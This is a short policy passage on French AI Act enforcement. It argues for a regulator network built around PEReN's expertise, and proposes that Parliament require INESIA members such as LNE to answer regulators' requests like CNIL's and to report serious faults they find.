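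An official French report on digital regulation, available on Vie publique, proposes a network of regulators with PEReN's expertise at the centre. This suits the AI Act better than letting INESIA impose fines. The authorities can already obtain documents and data on INESIA's behalf, provided French law gives them their powers. A company is also more likely to let LNE test an unfinished product if LNE cannot fine it for what it finds.

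Nobody has to provide this support, which is a weakness of the arrangement. INESIA's members have other priorities and could turn down a request from CNIL for a test. INESIA also has no duty to tell a regulator about a serious fault it finds on its own initiative.

Parliament could correct this in the new bill by requiring INESIA's members to answer regulators' requests within a fixed time, with staff reserved for the purpose, and to report serious faults to the competent authority even when nobody has asked. The bill could also keep LNE out of cases involving its own customers. These duties would cost money, but much less than a new authority, and CNIL's seven specialists would know what help they could count on.
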